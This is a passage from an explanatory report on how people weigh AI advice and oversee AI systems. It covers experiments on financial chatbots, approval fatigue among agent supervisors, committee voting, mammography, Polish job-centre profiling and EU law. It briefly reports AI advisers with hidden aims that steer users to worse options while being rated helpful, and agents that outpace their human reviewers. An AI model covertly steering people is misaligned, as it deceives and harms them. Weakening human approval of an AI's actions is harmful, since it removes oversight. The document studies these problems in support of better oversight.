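Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before offering one. Analysts could mark decision points as they work and state their assumptions aloud. Organisations could identify which decisions need an independent judgement and set aside time for them. The trial tested none of these ideas, and the number of people who abandoned a position they had already taken suggests that asking for their view first would not be enough alone.

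Turner, a data scientist, suggests giving the agent standing instructions to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. He also wants to know how the alternatives would change his conclusions. At Greenfields, this would have required only 16 analyses, which an agent could run quickly. The board could then have seen how many met its threshold, although someone would still have had to decide which alternatives to include.

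### A choice with a right answer

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice where following advice could be plainly right or wrong. Participants in an online experiment decided how much to put into an index fund in each period, then chose between two providers. Both funds tracked the same virtual index and differed only in their fees:

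final value = (x − β)(1 − α) × growth

Here x is the amount the investor pays in each period, β is a commission on each purchase, and α is the share of the fund the provider takes at the end. Both funds grow at the same rate, so one provider leaves the investor with more money however the market performs.

Suppose provider A charges €1 per purchase and 10% at the end, while provider B charges €5 per purchase and 2% at the end. For someone investing €40 at a time, A is better, because 39 × 0.90 is 35.1 and 35 × 0.98 is 34.3. Above €50 per purchase, B is better. The answer is certain but takes some working out, so advice could be useful.

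A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini promoted a randomly chosen provider. Compared with no advice, it raised the share of participants choosing the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that provider, and lowered the share by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The 52.9-point difference gives a weight of about 0.53 on the chatbot's advice. If participants gave good and bad advice the same weight, about 55% would have chosen correctly without advice, 79% with good advice and 26% with bad advice.

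Participants therefore kept some of the bad advice out of their decisions, but still did much worse than people without a chatbot. The figures are also not evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. A chatbot that promoted each provider half the time would have left investors slightly worse off, by about 3 points.

Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice did not detectably reduce its influence. Human advisers, who earned a commission if the investor chose the provider they promoted, had less effect than the bank's chatbot, by 9.9 points when the advice was good and 13.6 points when it was bad. Their implied weight was about 0.3. People who said they worked as financial advisers did better than the lay advisers, but not as well as the chatbot.

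Greubel and colleagues tentatively attribute the chatbot's advantage to more persuasive arguments, because its conversations scored higher for persuasiveness and the scores predicted success. But GPT-5 mini produced both the advice and the scores, and it may simply have rated its own style more highly.

People may also be happy with bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options before and after consulting an AI adviser. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 points in financial decisions. Yet 79% to 87% of participants in those decisions called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. A company that monitored its advice tool through satisfaction surveys could easily miss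 such steering.

### Approving an agent's work

The participants in these experiments made only a few decisions each, but someone supervising an agent may have to approve dozens of actions, such as running a command or editing a file, in one task. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), careful approval requires the person to judge each step as an expert in the task would, anticipate unintended effects, and remember the plan and what the agent has already done. The information they need is scattered across the agent's reasoning, commands and messages, and the agent can produce it faster than they can read it.

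Many people respond by paying less attention to each request, which is known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers took shortcuts by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Time pressure may encourage both approval fatigue and these shortcuts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

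Anthropic acknowledges in its guidance on trustworthy agents that users sometimes tune out repeated requests. Claude Code therefore has a Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent starts. This directs attention to the strategy, where a person's judgement is probably most useful. But the user sees the agent's approach before working out their own. A plan for Greenfields that proposed measuring yield per hectare could look reasonable even though it left out operating costs.

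How often a person is involved is weak evidence of how well that person checks. Cosmic, a software vendor, repeats research findings that 73% of agents' tool calls (uses of other software) appear to have a human in the loop and only 0.8% appear irreversible. Even an exact approval rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 20 and one who rejects 20 at random both approve 98% of requests.

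Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising agents erodes the skills it requires. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They also warn that developers may train later models on people's feedback, so careless approvals could reinforce behaviour that nobody checked. Their position paper takes some of its evidence from self-reports and from other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The argument is plausible, but long-term studies of people who supervise agents would test it better.

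*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long task. It recommends human decisions at set points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. This should help people concentrate on actions such as deleting data or moving money. It would help less with choices like those at Greenfields. Picking a measure of productivity there was harmless and easy to reverse, and an agent could make that choice the same way every time without recording an error.

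## Committees that see the same advice

Institutions often give an important decision to several people so that one person's mistake doesn't determine the outcome. A committee can protect against a model's bias only if its members don't all make the same mistake, and reading the same advice makes a shared mistake more likely. How much this matters depends on how the committee combines its members' views.

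Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, asked whether groups are more or less biased than individuals. They found fewer than 30 studies that compared the two, covering 15 biases, and seven of the biases had only one study each. Groups were more biased in some and less biased in others. The most common result was that groups amplified the bias, but it was not common enough to be a rule. They concluded that the question has no general answer, and used a mathematical model to work out when each result should occur.

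### From individual views to a group choice

The model, which the psychologist J. H. Davis introduced in 1973, has two steps. The first calculates how likely each initial split of opinion is. If each of r members has a chance p of favouring the wrong option, independently of the others, then

chance that exactly k members are wrong = C(r, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ʳ⁻ᵏ

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of r. The second step is a "social decision scheme", which gives the chance that a group starting from each split will end up choosing the wrong option. Multiplying the two for each split and adding up the results gives the group's overall chance of being wrong.

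A scheme describes how a group behaves, which may differ from its official rules. A jury that must be unanimous still follows a majority scheme if the larger faction usually persuades the others. According to Kerr and colleagues, majority schemes have the widest support in experiments, especially on questions where nobody can prove which answer is right.

Suppose five teachers decide together whether a pupil needs the remedial class. On a certain kind of case, each teacher would choose wrongly 40% of the time without advice and 60% of the time after wrong advice from the model.

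| How the group decides | Wrong without advice | Wrong after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher alone | 40% | 60% |
| The majority wins | 32% | 68% |
| Every option with a supporter is equally likely to win | 47% | 53% |
| One correct member convinces the rest | 1% | 8% |
| One mistaken member convinces the rest | 92% | 99% |

The advice raises a single teacher's chance of error by 20 points and a five-person majority's by more than 36. If the model makes the same error about many pupils, majority voting therefore nearly doubles the bias that the advice introduces. A majority vote is more likely than a single member to produce the more common view, so voting reduces errors while each member is usually right and increases them once the advice makes each member usually wrong. The effect grows with the size of the committee. With 11 teachers, the advice raises the chance of a wrong decision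 from 25% to 75%. Voting also increases the benefit of good advice. If advice cut each teacher's chance of error from 40% to 20%, the five-person majority would be wrong only 6% of the time.

*Propagation of Individual Bias through Group Judgment*, by Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002), reports experiments in which majority rule combined people's information well on some problems but did not reduce their bias on the hardest ones.

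Whether a committee enlarges a bias also depends on how close the case is. Kerr and colleagues give the example of press coverage that makes each juror 10 percentage points more likely to convict. In a close case, where the coverage raises each juror's chance of convicting from 45% to 55%, the chance that a five-person jury convicts by majority vote rises from 41% to 59%. When the evidence is weak and the coverage raises each juror's chance from 5% to 15%, the jury's chance rises by less than 3 points.

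Discussion can look more useful than it is when the evidence clearly favors one side. In a 1978 experiment by Kaplan and Miller, mock jurors thought a defendant guiltier when his own lawyer behaved obnoxiously than when the prosecutor did, but the difference disappeared after ten minutes of deliberation. Kaplan and Miller argued that discussing the evidence had made the jurors rely less on their prejudices. Kerr and colleagues reply that the evidence was lopsided, so deciding by majority would have reduced the bias anyway. Similarly, an employer that tested a hiring panel on clear cases could conclude that panels remove a model's bias, even though they would increase it on close cases.

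Something like the last row of the table happens when a wrong answer is more persuasive than the right one. Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins gave four-person groups problems that can lead people to judge two events together as more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. When three of the four members had answered correctly beforehand, the group still got it wrong 58% of the time. Fluent advice from a model could make a wrong answer more persuasive in the same way, although the experiment didn't involve a model.

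### One objection or a majority

A committee that reviews a model's advice often has the different task of noticing when something is wrong. Suppose each of the five teachers independently has a 20% chance of spotting an error in the model's recommendation. At least one of them will spot it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), but three or more will do so only 6% of the time. In 61% of cases, one or two teachers will spot the error and the majority will outvote them.

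The school could instead act on any single objection, but people also object to good advice. If each teacher has a 5% chance of objecting to a correct recommendation, at least one will object 23% of the time. Suppose the model is wrong about 10 pupils in 100. The teachers would object to about 7 of its 10 errors and about 20 of its 90 correct recommendations, so about three objections in four would be mistaken. Reversing the recommendation after every objection would make the decisions worse. An objection is more useful as a reason to review the case, if whoever reviews it can tell good objections from bad ones.

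### What shared advice does to the arithmetic

These calculations assume that the teachers' mistakes are independent once they have seen the advice. In practice, some errors are easier to spot than others. In the extreme case, every teacher spots the same 20% of the model's errors and misses the rest. The committee then catches only that 20% too, whether it needs one objection or three.

Teachers who read the same advice are more likely to make mistakes on the same cases, even if they then judge independently. Suppose the model is wrong in 30% of cases, and each teacher errs 60% of the time after wrong advice and 20% of the time after right advice. Each teacher is then wrong in 32% of cases. If each consulted a different model, with unrelated errors, a majority of the five would be wrong in 19% of cases. If all five consulted the same model, a majority would be wrong in 25% of cases, although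 each teacher would be just as accurate. The committee's errors would also be concentrated in the cases the model gets wrong, so the committee can pass on the model's bias.

Separate AI systems can still make the same errors, as the shared defaults of the analysts' agents suggested. Academic peer review offers some evidence. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. A detection tool classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. If these were spread at random, about a fifth of papers with four reviews would have received at least two of them.

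In a simulation with 60 of the papers, scores from AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers were also more generous, with averages of 7.3 for those using GPT and 6.1 for those using Claude, compared with 4.3 for people. Averaging the two AI scores would not have removed this shared generosity. The correlation is harder to interpret, since two reviewers can also agree because both recognise a good paper. Baumann and colleagues found that human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did, but this is weak evidence of quality, because the people deciding had read the human reviews.

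### Why discussion may not rescue the member who noticed

If committee members discuss the advice, and the one teacher who spots an error could always convince the others, the panel would catch 67% of the model's errors instead of 6%. Kerr and colleagues draw on work by the psychologist Patrick Laughlin to explain when one member can convince the rest. The members must share a standard for judging answers, have enough information to find the right one, and be able to recognise it when someone proposes it. The person who has the right answer also needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

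An arithmetic mistake meets these conditions, but a model's bias usually doesn't, because it shows up across many cases and the committee is looking at only one. A teacher who suspects that the model overrates the needs of pupils in group A can't prove it from one pupil's file.

Kerr and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, and later ones by Stasser's team, as evidence that group members seldom bring up information the others lack. In the 1985 experiment, groups of four students chose between three candidates for student president. When every member read all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided that candidate's good points among the members, so that nobody could see all of them, fewer than a quarter did. These groups had the same facts between them but didn't pool them.

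Chance partly explains why committees discuss facts everyone knows more often than facts only one member knows. If each of five members has an independent 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all five comes up 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), and a fact known to one comes up 30% of the time. Everyone on the committee has seen the model's recommendation, so it is almost certain to come up. A detail that contradicts it may be in only one member's notes, which makes it less likely to be mentioned.

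### Groups that worked with an AI

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals. Online participants predicted whether each of six real defendants would reoffend within two years, after seeing the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Ninety-three participants worked alone, and 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three that had to agree on an answer in a chatroom.

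| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and were not significantly more accurate. In the chat logs, some members proposed going with the AI when the group couldn't agree, which may be one reason groups followed it more often.

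As a rough calculation, suppose each member of a group would have followed the AI as often as the people who worked alone, three-person groups went with their majority, and two-person groups that split went with the AI. Groups would then have followed right advice 77% of the time and wrong advice 65% of the time, close to the actual 76% and 68%. So the groups needn't have trusted the AI more than individuals did. Using it to settle disagreements could largely account for the result.

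The results on race are mixed. Individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. But groups were no less inclined than individuals to predict reoffending more often for Black defendants, even though the researchers had chosen defendants so that the true rates were equal. The racial gap in false alarms (wrong predictions that someone would reoffend) was 12 points for groups and 19 for individuals, not a significant difference. The AI's own gap was 33 points across the profiles used in the study. Both groups and individuals therefore probably reduced the AI's bias, but the experiment doesn't establish that groups reduced it more.

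### Paid dissent and second opinions

If groups agree with an AI too easily, someone could argue against it on purpose. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave this role to a language model. The 120 groups again predicted reoffending, with help from a risk model that the researchers had trained on data containing no Black defendants with few previous offences. Each member made a prediction before seeing the risk model's, and after a discussion the group decided by majority. The devil's advocate argued against either the risk model's prediction or the group's initial majority, and it either raised its points once at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

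Only one of the four versions, the one that argued against the AI throughout, made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. It raised accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly 6 percentage points. The evidence is thin (p = 0.047), since with four versions there is almost a one-in-five chance that at least one would reach significance by luck. The improvement came mainly on defendants like those in the training data. There was no clear benefit for Black defendants with few previous offences, for whom the model was least reliable and a critic would have been most useful. Groups with this advocate also gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings, so an organisation that asked its committees which version they preferred might well drop this one.

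A second opinion is a milder kind of dissent. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that judged 15 of them correctly. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some also saw the judgement of another person who had worked without the AI. These participants followed the AI less both when it was wrong and when it was right, so their accuracy didn't change.

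The quality of the second opinions probably explains much of this. The researchers chose peers by how often they agreed with the AI, and one set agreed with it on only 30% of the reviews. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was right on 75% of the reviews, those peers were right on at most 55%. Participants took the peers' disagreement as a reason to doubt the AI but couldn't tell whether the doubt was justified.

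In a second experiment, with 516 people, second opinions had much the same effect whether they supposedly came from a person or from another AI. In a third, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for it. Those who asked at least once followed wrong advice less often and did not reject more correct advice, but only when the peers usually agreed with the AI. That finding is tentative, because people who ask for help may differ from those who don't. Still, Lu and colleagues' results give committees a reason to consider who dissents and on which cases, as well as how often.

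### Breast screening

In breast-screening programmes in much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and if either finds something suspicious, a panel discusses whether to recall the woman for more tests. An AI system can show the radiologists its findings while they read, or it can act as another independent reader whose findings they don't see until they have finished.

The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm used the first arrangement. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of about 55,000 women, and a flag from any of the three sent the case to a panel. In 2025, Karin Dembrower and colleagues reported what the panels did with cases only one reader had flagged (*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*).

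| Flagged only by | Cases sent to the panel | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |

Panels were about three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist alone as one flagged by the AI alone. Yet 22% of the women they recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those they recalled after a radiologist's flag. The panels seem to have required much stronger evidence before acting on the AI's finding. Perhaps they distrusted a finding that no colleague had made, or could more easily see what had worried a colleague.

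These figures don't prove that the panels should have recalled more of the women whom only the AI had flagged. The panels may have picked out the few convincing flags and correctly dismissed the other 1,800. As with defendants whom judges detain, nobody tested the women who weren't recalled, so only cancers that appear later can show how many the panels missed. The AI's lone flags also increased the number of cases the panels had to discuss by about half.

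The PRAIM study followed more than 460,000 women in Germany's national breast screening programme, some of whose radiologists used an AI viewer. The viewer labelled many mammograms as normal from the start. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported in 2025 that the alert appeared 3,959 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. But radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so some of that difference could reflect which mammograms they used it for.

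The Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women avoided this problem by randomly assigning them to screening with or without AI. The AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and showed the radiologists its findings. Besides the higher detection rate, results published in 2026 cover cancers found between screening rounds, many of which screening had missed. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that the AI caused a large increase in the number of dangerous cancers that radiologists overlooked.

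That is reassuring about accurate AI, but it is weaker evidence about a system with a blind spot. The two earlier mammography experiments found that radiologists tend to follow an AI's wrong suggestions and overlook cancers it has missed. An independent radiologist is as likely to find such a cancer as before, and can bring it to the panel without a majority. None of these trials compared the two arrangements directly, so the size of this advantage in ordinary screening is unknown.

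## Benefits offices and laws that require a human decision

Few public offices can afford the two independent readers and the panel that breast-screening programmes use. In Poland's job centres, a single clerk reviewed the output of a system that sorted unemployed people into three categories of help. The system ran from 2014 to 2019, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The clerk interviewed each person at a computer, the system scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the final score determined the category. Niklas counts 24 pieces of data per person in *Profiling the unemployed*. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 ready-made answers.

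The system put 2% of people in profile I, for those who needed little help, and 65% in profile II, which gave access to most programmes. The other 33% went into profile III, which gave access to very few. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded many unemployed people from these programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal.

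Clerks could change the category the system assigned, but they accepted it in 99.4% of cases. Such a low override rate limits how much review can change a gap between groups. Suppose the system put group A in profile III 10 percentage points more often than group B, and the groups were the same size. Even if every change narrowed that gap, it would still be 8.8 points.

A low override rate would be fine if the categories were nearly always right, which seems unlikely here. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, argue that the system failed basic methodological standards because the data on unemployed people were unreliable and the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis.

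### Why the clerks changed so little

Niklas reports that the rules made a person's category difficult to change. Accounts of the system also mention clerks' lack of time, their fear of trouble with superiors and their belief that the computer was objective. Only the last is automation bias in the psychological sense. A clerk who thought the score was wrong might still have left it alone if changing it meant extra work and an awkward conversation with a manager.

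Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, similarly point out that research on human review has concentrated on the limits of human thinking. They identified four kinds of influence on clerks in Poland: policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology.

The override rate may also understate the clerks' influence. A clerk who thought someone needed training could choose the interview answers that led to profile II, and would then have no reason to change the result. Nobody can tell whether the system made the clerks' decisions more or less biased, because nobody knows what categories they would have chosen without it.

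A legal challenge by Poland's human rights ombudsman ended the system. In 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in a statute which data the job centres could collect for profiling, instead of leaving this to a minister. The Tribunal did not base its ruling on whether the clerks' review worked.

### Dutch experiments before and after a scandal

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people trust algorithms too much. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, the first group should have been more likely to follow the prediction.

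| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | no | not tested |
| 2 | 904 | no | yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | no | no |

The second and third experiments also varied the teacher's ethnic background. In the second, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. This selective adherence was therefore not specific to algorithmic advice.

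The absence of automation bias in the comparison means only that people did not trust the algorithm more than an expert. They could still have trusted both too much.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the third experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a risk model that included lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The government resigned over this in January 2021. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms, which would explain why they showed no selective adherence.

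That is plausible, but the experiments differed in their participants as well as their timing. Civil servants might have resisted the stereotype before the scandal too, or they might have answered more cautiously in a study than they would at work. An experiment with civil servants before the scandal could have separated these explanations, but none exists. Even if the researchers are right, it is unclear how long such alertness lasts after press coverage fades.

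A Dutch experiment with police officers, *‘Just like I thought’*, found that they trusted and followed recommendations from a mock predictive policing system when these matched their own professional judgement. Explanations did not affect their trust. As with the recruiters, such agreement is only weak evidence of selective adherence. Either way, officers who keep to their own view can block a faulty recommendation or a fair one that would have corrected their own bias.

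### What counts as a human decision in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

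Because of the word "solely", an organisation could try to avoid the law by having an employee approve every score and arguing that a person had made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the details as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

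This was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make or end a contract (National Law Review). It also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it (Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*).

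The legal test of whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score is similar to measuring the weight of advice. The German court had found that the score normally determines whether and how a lender makes a contract, which implies a weight near 1. Polish clerks who accepted 99.4% of categories would look similar, but the ruling concerned a private company's score, and Article 22 allows national law to authorise automated decisions with suitable safeguards. It is less clear how the test applies to a weight of 0.4 or 0.5, which many of the experiments found.

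The test also measures influence, not bias. A lender could respond by telling staff to rely less on the score, which would replace some of the score's bias with the staff's own.

### Oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, termed automation bias in the Act.

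Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the Dutch experiments suggest that it may be the wrong one to single out. They found no extra trust in algorithms, but one found selective adherence, which Article 14 does not mention. Awareness is also a weak remedy. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, a warning that AI makes mistakes hardly changed people's errors while the AI was giving advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on the providers of AI systems and so neglecting how design and working conditions cause automation bias. For example, a software supplier cannot fix the Polish clerks' lack of time.

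Article 14 has a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches and their errors were independent, they would both confirm only 9% of them. The figure would be higher if they tended to make the same mistakes.

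None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

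Systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A benefits office that introduced a profiling tool in 2026 could therefore run it for about four years before Article 14 applied.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the checking that the policies require. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without addressing their problems. An agency can adopt a doubtful tool and reassure the public that an official makes the final decision. If the tool then harms people, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official.

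Green proposes shifting the burden that these policies place on individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval.

For a system like Poland's, an agency could have given clerks a set of past cases, some deliberately put in the wrong category, as researchers did with radiologists. It could then have counted how many wrong categories the clerks corrected and how many correct ones they changed to wrong ones. The hard part would be agreeing on the right category for each person.

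The first half of Green's argument is too sweeping if it means that human review never works. Allegheny's screeners narrowed their tool's racial gap, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment kept most of a biased model's preference out of their choices. But a law that only required a human decision could not have guaranteed either result, so both cases support Green's demand for evidence about each system.

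A stronger objection is that the demand is one-sided, because officials who decide without an algorithm have biases too but don't have to prove their accuracy first. An agency that rejected a tool because reviewers missed some of its errors might keep a worse human procedure. The test would be fairer if it also measured how officials decide without the tool.

### The power to adjust an algorithm

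*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) provides some evidence that human review can make an algorithm more acceptable while making the results worse. In the experiment, 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how 20 American pupils had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family background. Participants chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that the two were equally accurate on average, and the researchers had picked predictions that differed by at most two percentile points.

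The 108 participants who could not adjust the prediction they received chose the model 66% of the time. The 184 who could adjust it chose the model 7 percentage points more often. They were also more confident in the result, but their average error was larger, at 18.0 percentile points compared with 17.4 (p = 0.04).

The loss of accuracy is small, and the experiment measured error in either direction, so the adjustments may have added noise without adding bias. "Uptake" here refers only to participants' choice between a model and another person, not between a model and their own judgement.

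More worryingly, participants adjusted 64% of the better predictions but only 60% of the worst quarter, which were at least 26 points off. When they did adjust the worst ones, they changed them by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake". They did fail at this task, but it gave them little chance to succeed. A very large error probably meant that a pupil had done unusually well or badly for someone with that profile, and participants couldn't have known this because they saw only the facts that the model used. A clerk who talks to the unemployed person may have better information.

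Overall, the Swiss participants changed 63% of the predictions, about a hundred times the Polish clerks' rate, but made them slightly worse. Sele and Chugunova say in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) that the trade-off between uptake and accuracy will depend on how reliable the system is, how expert the reviewer is and whether the reviewer can make sense of the same information.

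### Accountability, appeal and dignity

Participants in that experiment strongly favoured human monitoring of algorithms that make important decisions. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), their average answer was 75. They may not have realised that their adjustments reduced accuracy, or they may have thought human control was worth that loss.

There are good reasons besides accuracy to want a human decision. Someone should have to answer for refusing a person's benefits, explain the refusal and listen to objections. People may also feel that an official who considers their circumstances and could decide either way respects their dignity, even if the answer is still no, and data on error rates can't show that they are wrong to feel this.

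But these reasons justify review only when the reviewer has the time and authority to change the outcome. Poland's system offered little such review, since clerks could hardly change a category and unemployed people couldn't appeal. Green warns about holding officials accountable for scores they can't explain or alter.

Appeals have one advantage over routine approval, because the person affected can supply facts that neither the model nor the official had. Independent information of this kind helped the child welfare workers. But appeals correct only the errors that people contest. Suppose a model wrongly refuses help to 100 people in each of two groups, and 40 people in the first group appeal but only 10 in the second, perhaps because fewer people in the second group know the rules or speak the language well. Even if every appeal succeeds, 60 people in the first group and 90 in the second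 still go without help, so the appeals have created a gap that the model's decisions didn't have. Appeals also leave the model's mistakes in people's favour uncorrected, because people who wrongly receive help have no reason to complain.

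## Review procedures tested by experiment

An agency seeking to meet Green's demand for evidence could start with experiments on particular review procedures. Most of these experiments measured accuracy, not bias, but they still show whether a procedure makes people follow advice less in general or helps them reject wrong advice.

### Answering before seeing the advice

In answer-first review, reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the model's advice. This is meant to encourage them to use the advice to check their judgement instead of replacing it.

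Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, provided early support. In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI got this right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people before they can accept an answer. These participants had to answer before seeing the advice, click to see it or wait 30 seconds for it.

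| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also followed good advice less often. The table implies that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so having people answer first may work no better than making them wait 30 seconds.

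Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found a similar effect among professionals. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their first answer. They took no longer than the others but found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

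In the averaging formula, both results look like a lower weight of advice, which trades some of the model's bias for the reviewer's own.

Other experiments found no clear effect. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 3 points higher when they saw the AI's opinion first than when they used it as a second opinion, but the difference was not significant. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites the evidence most relevant to bias, an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

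### Why answering first failed with heart sounds

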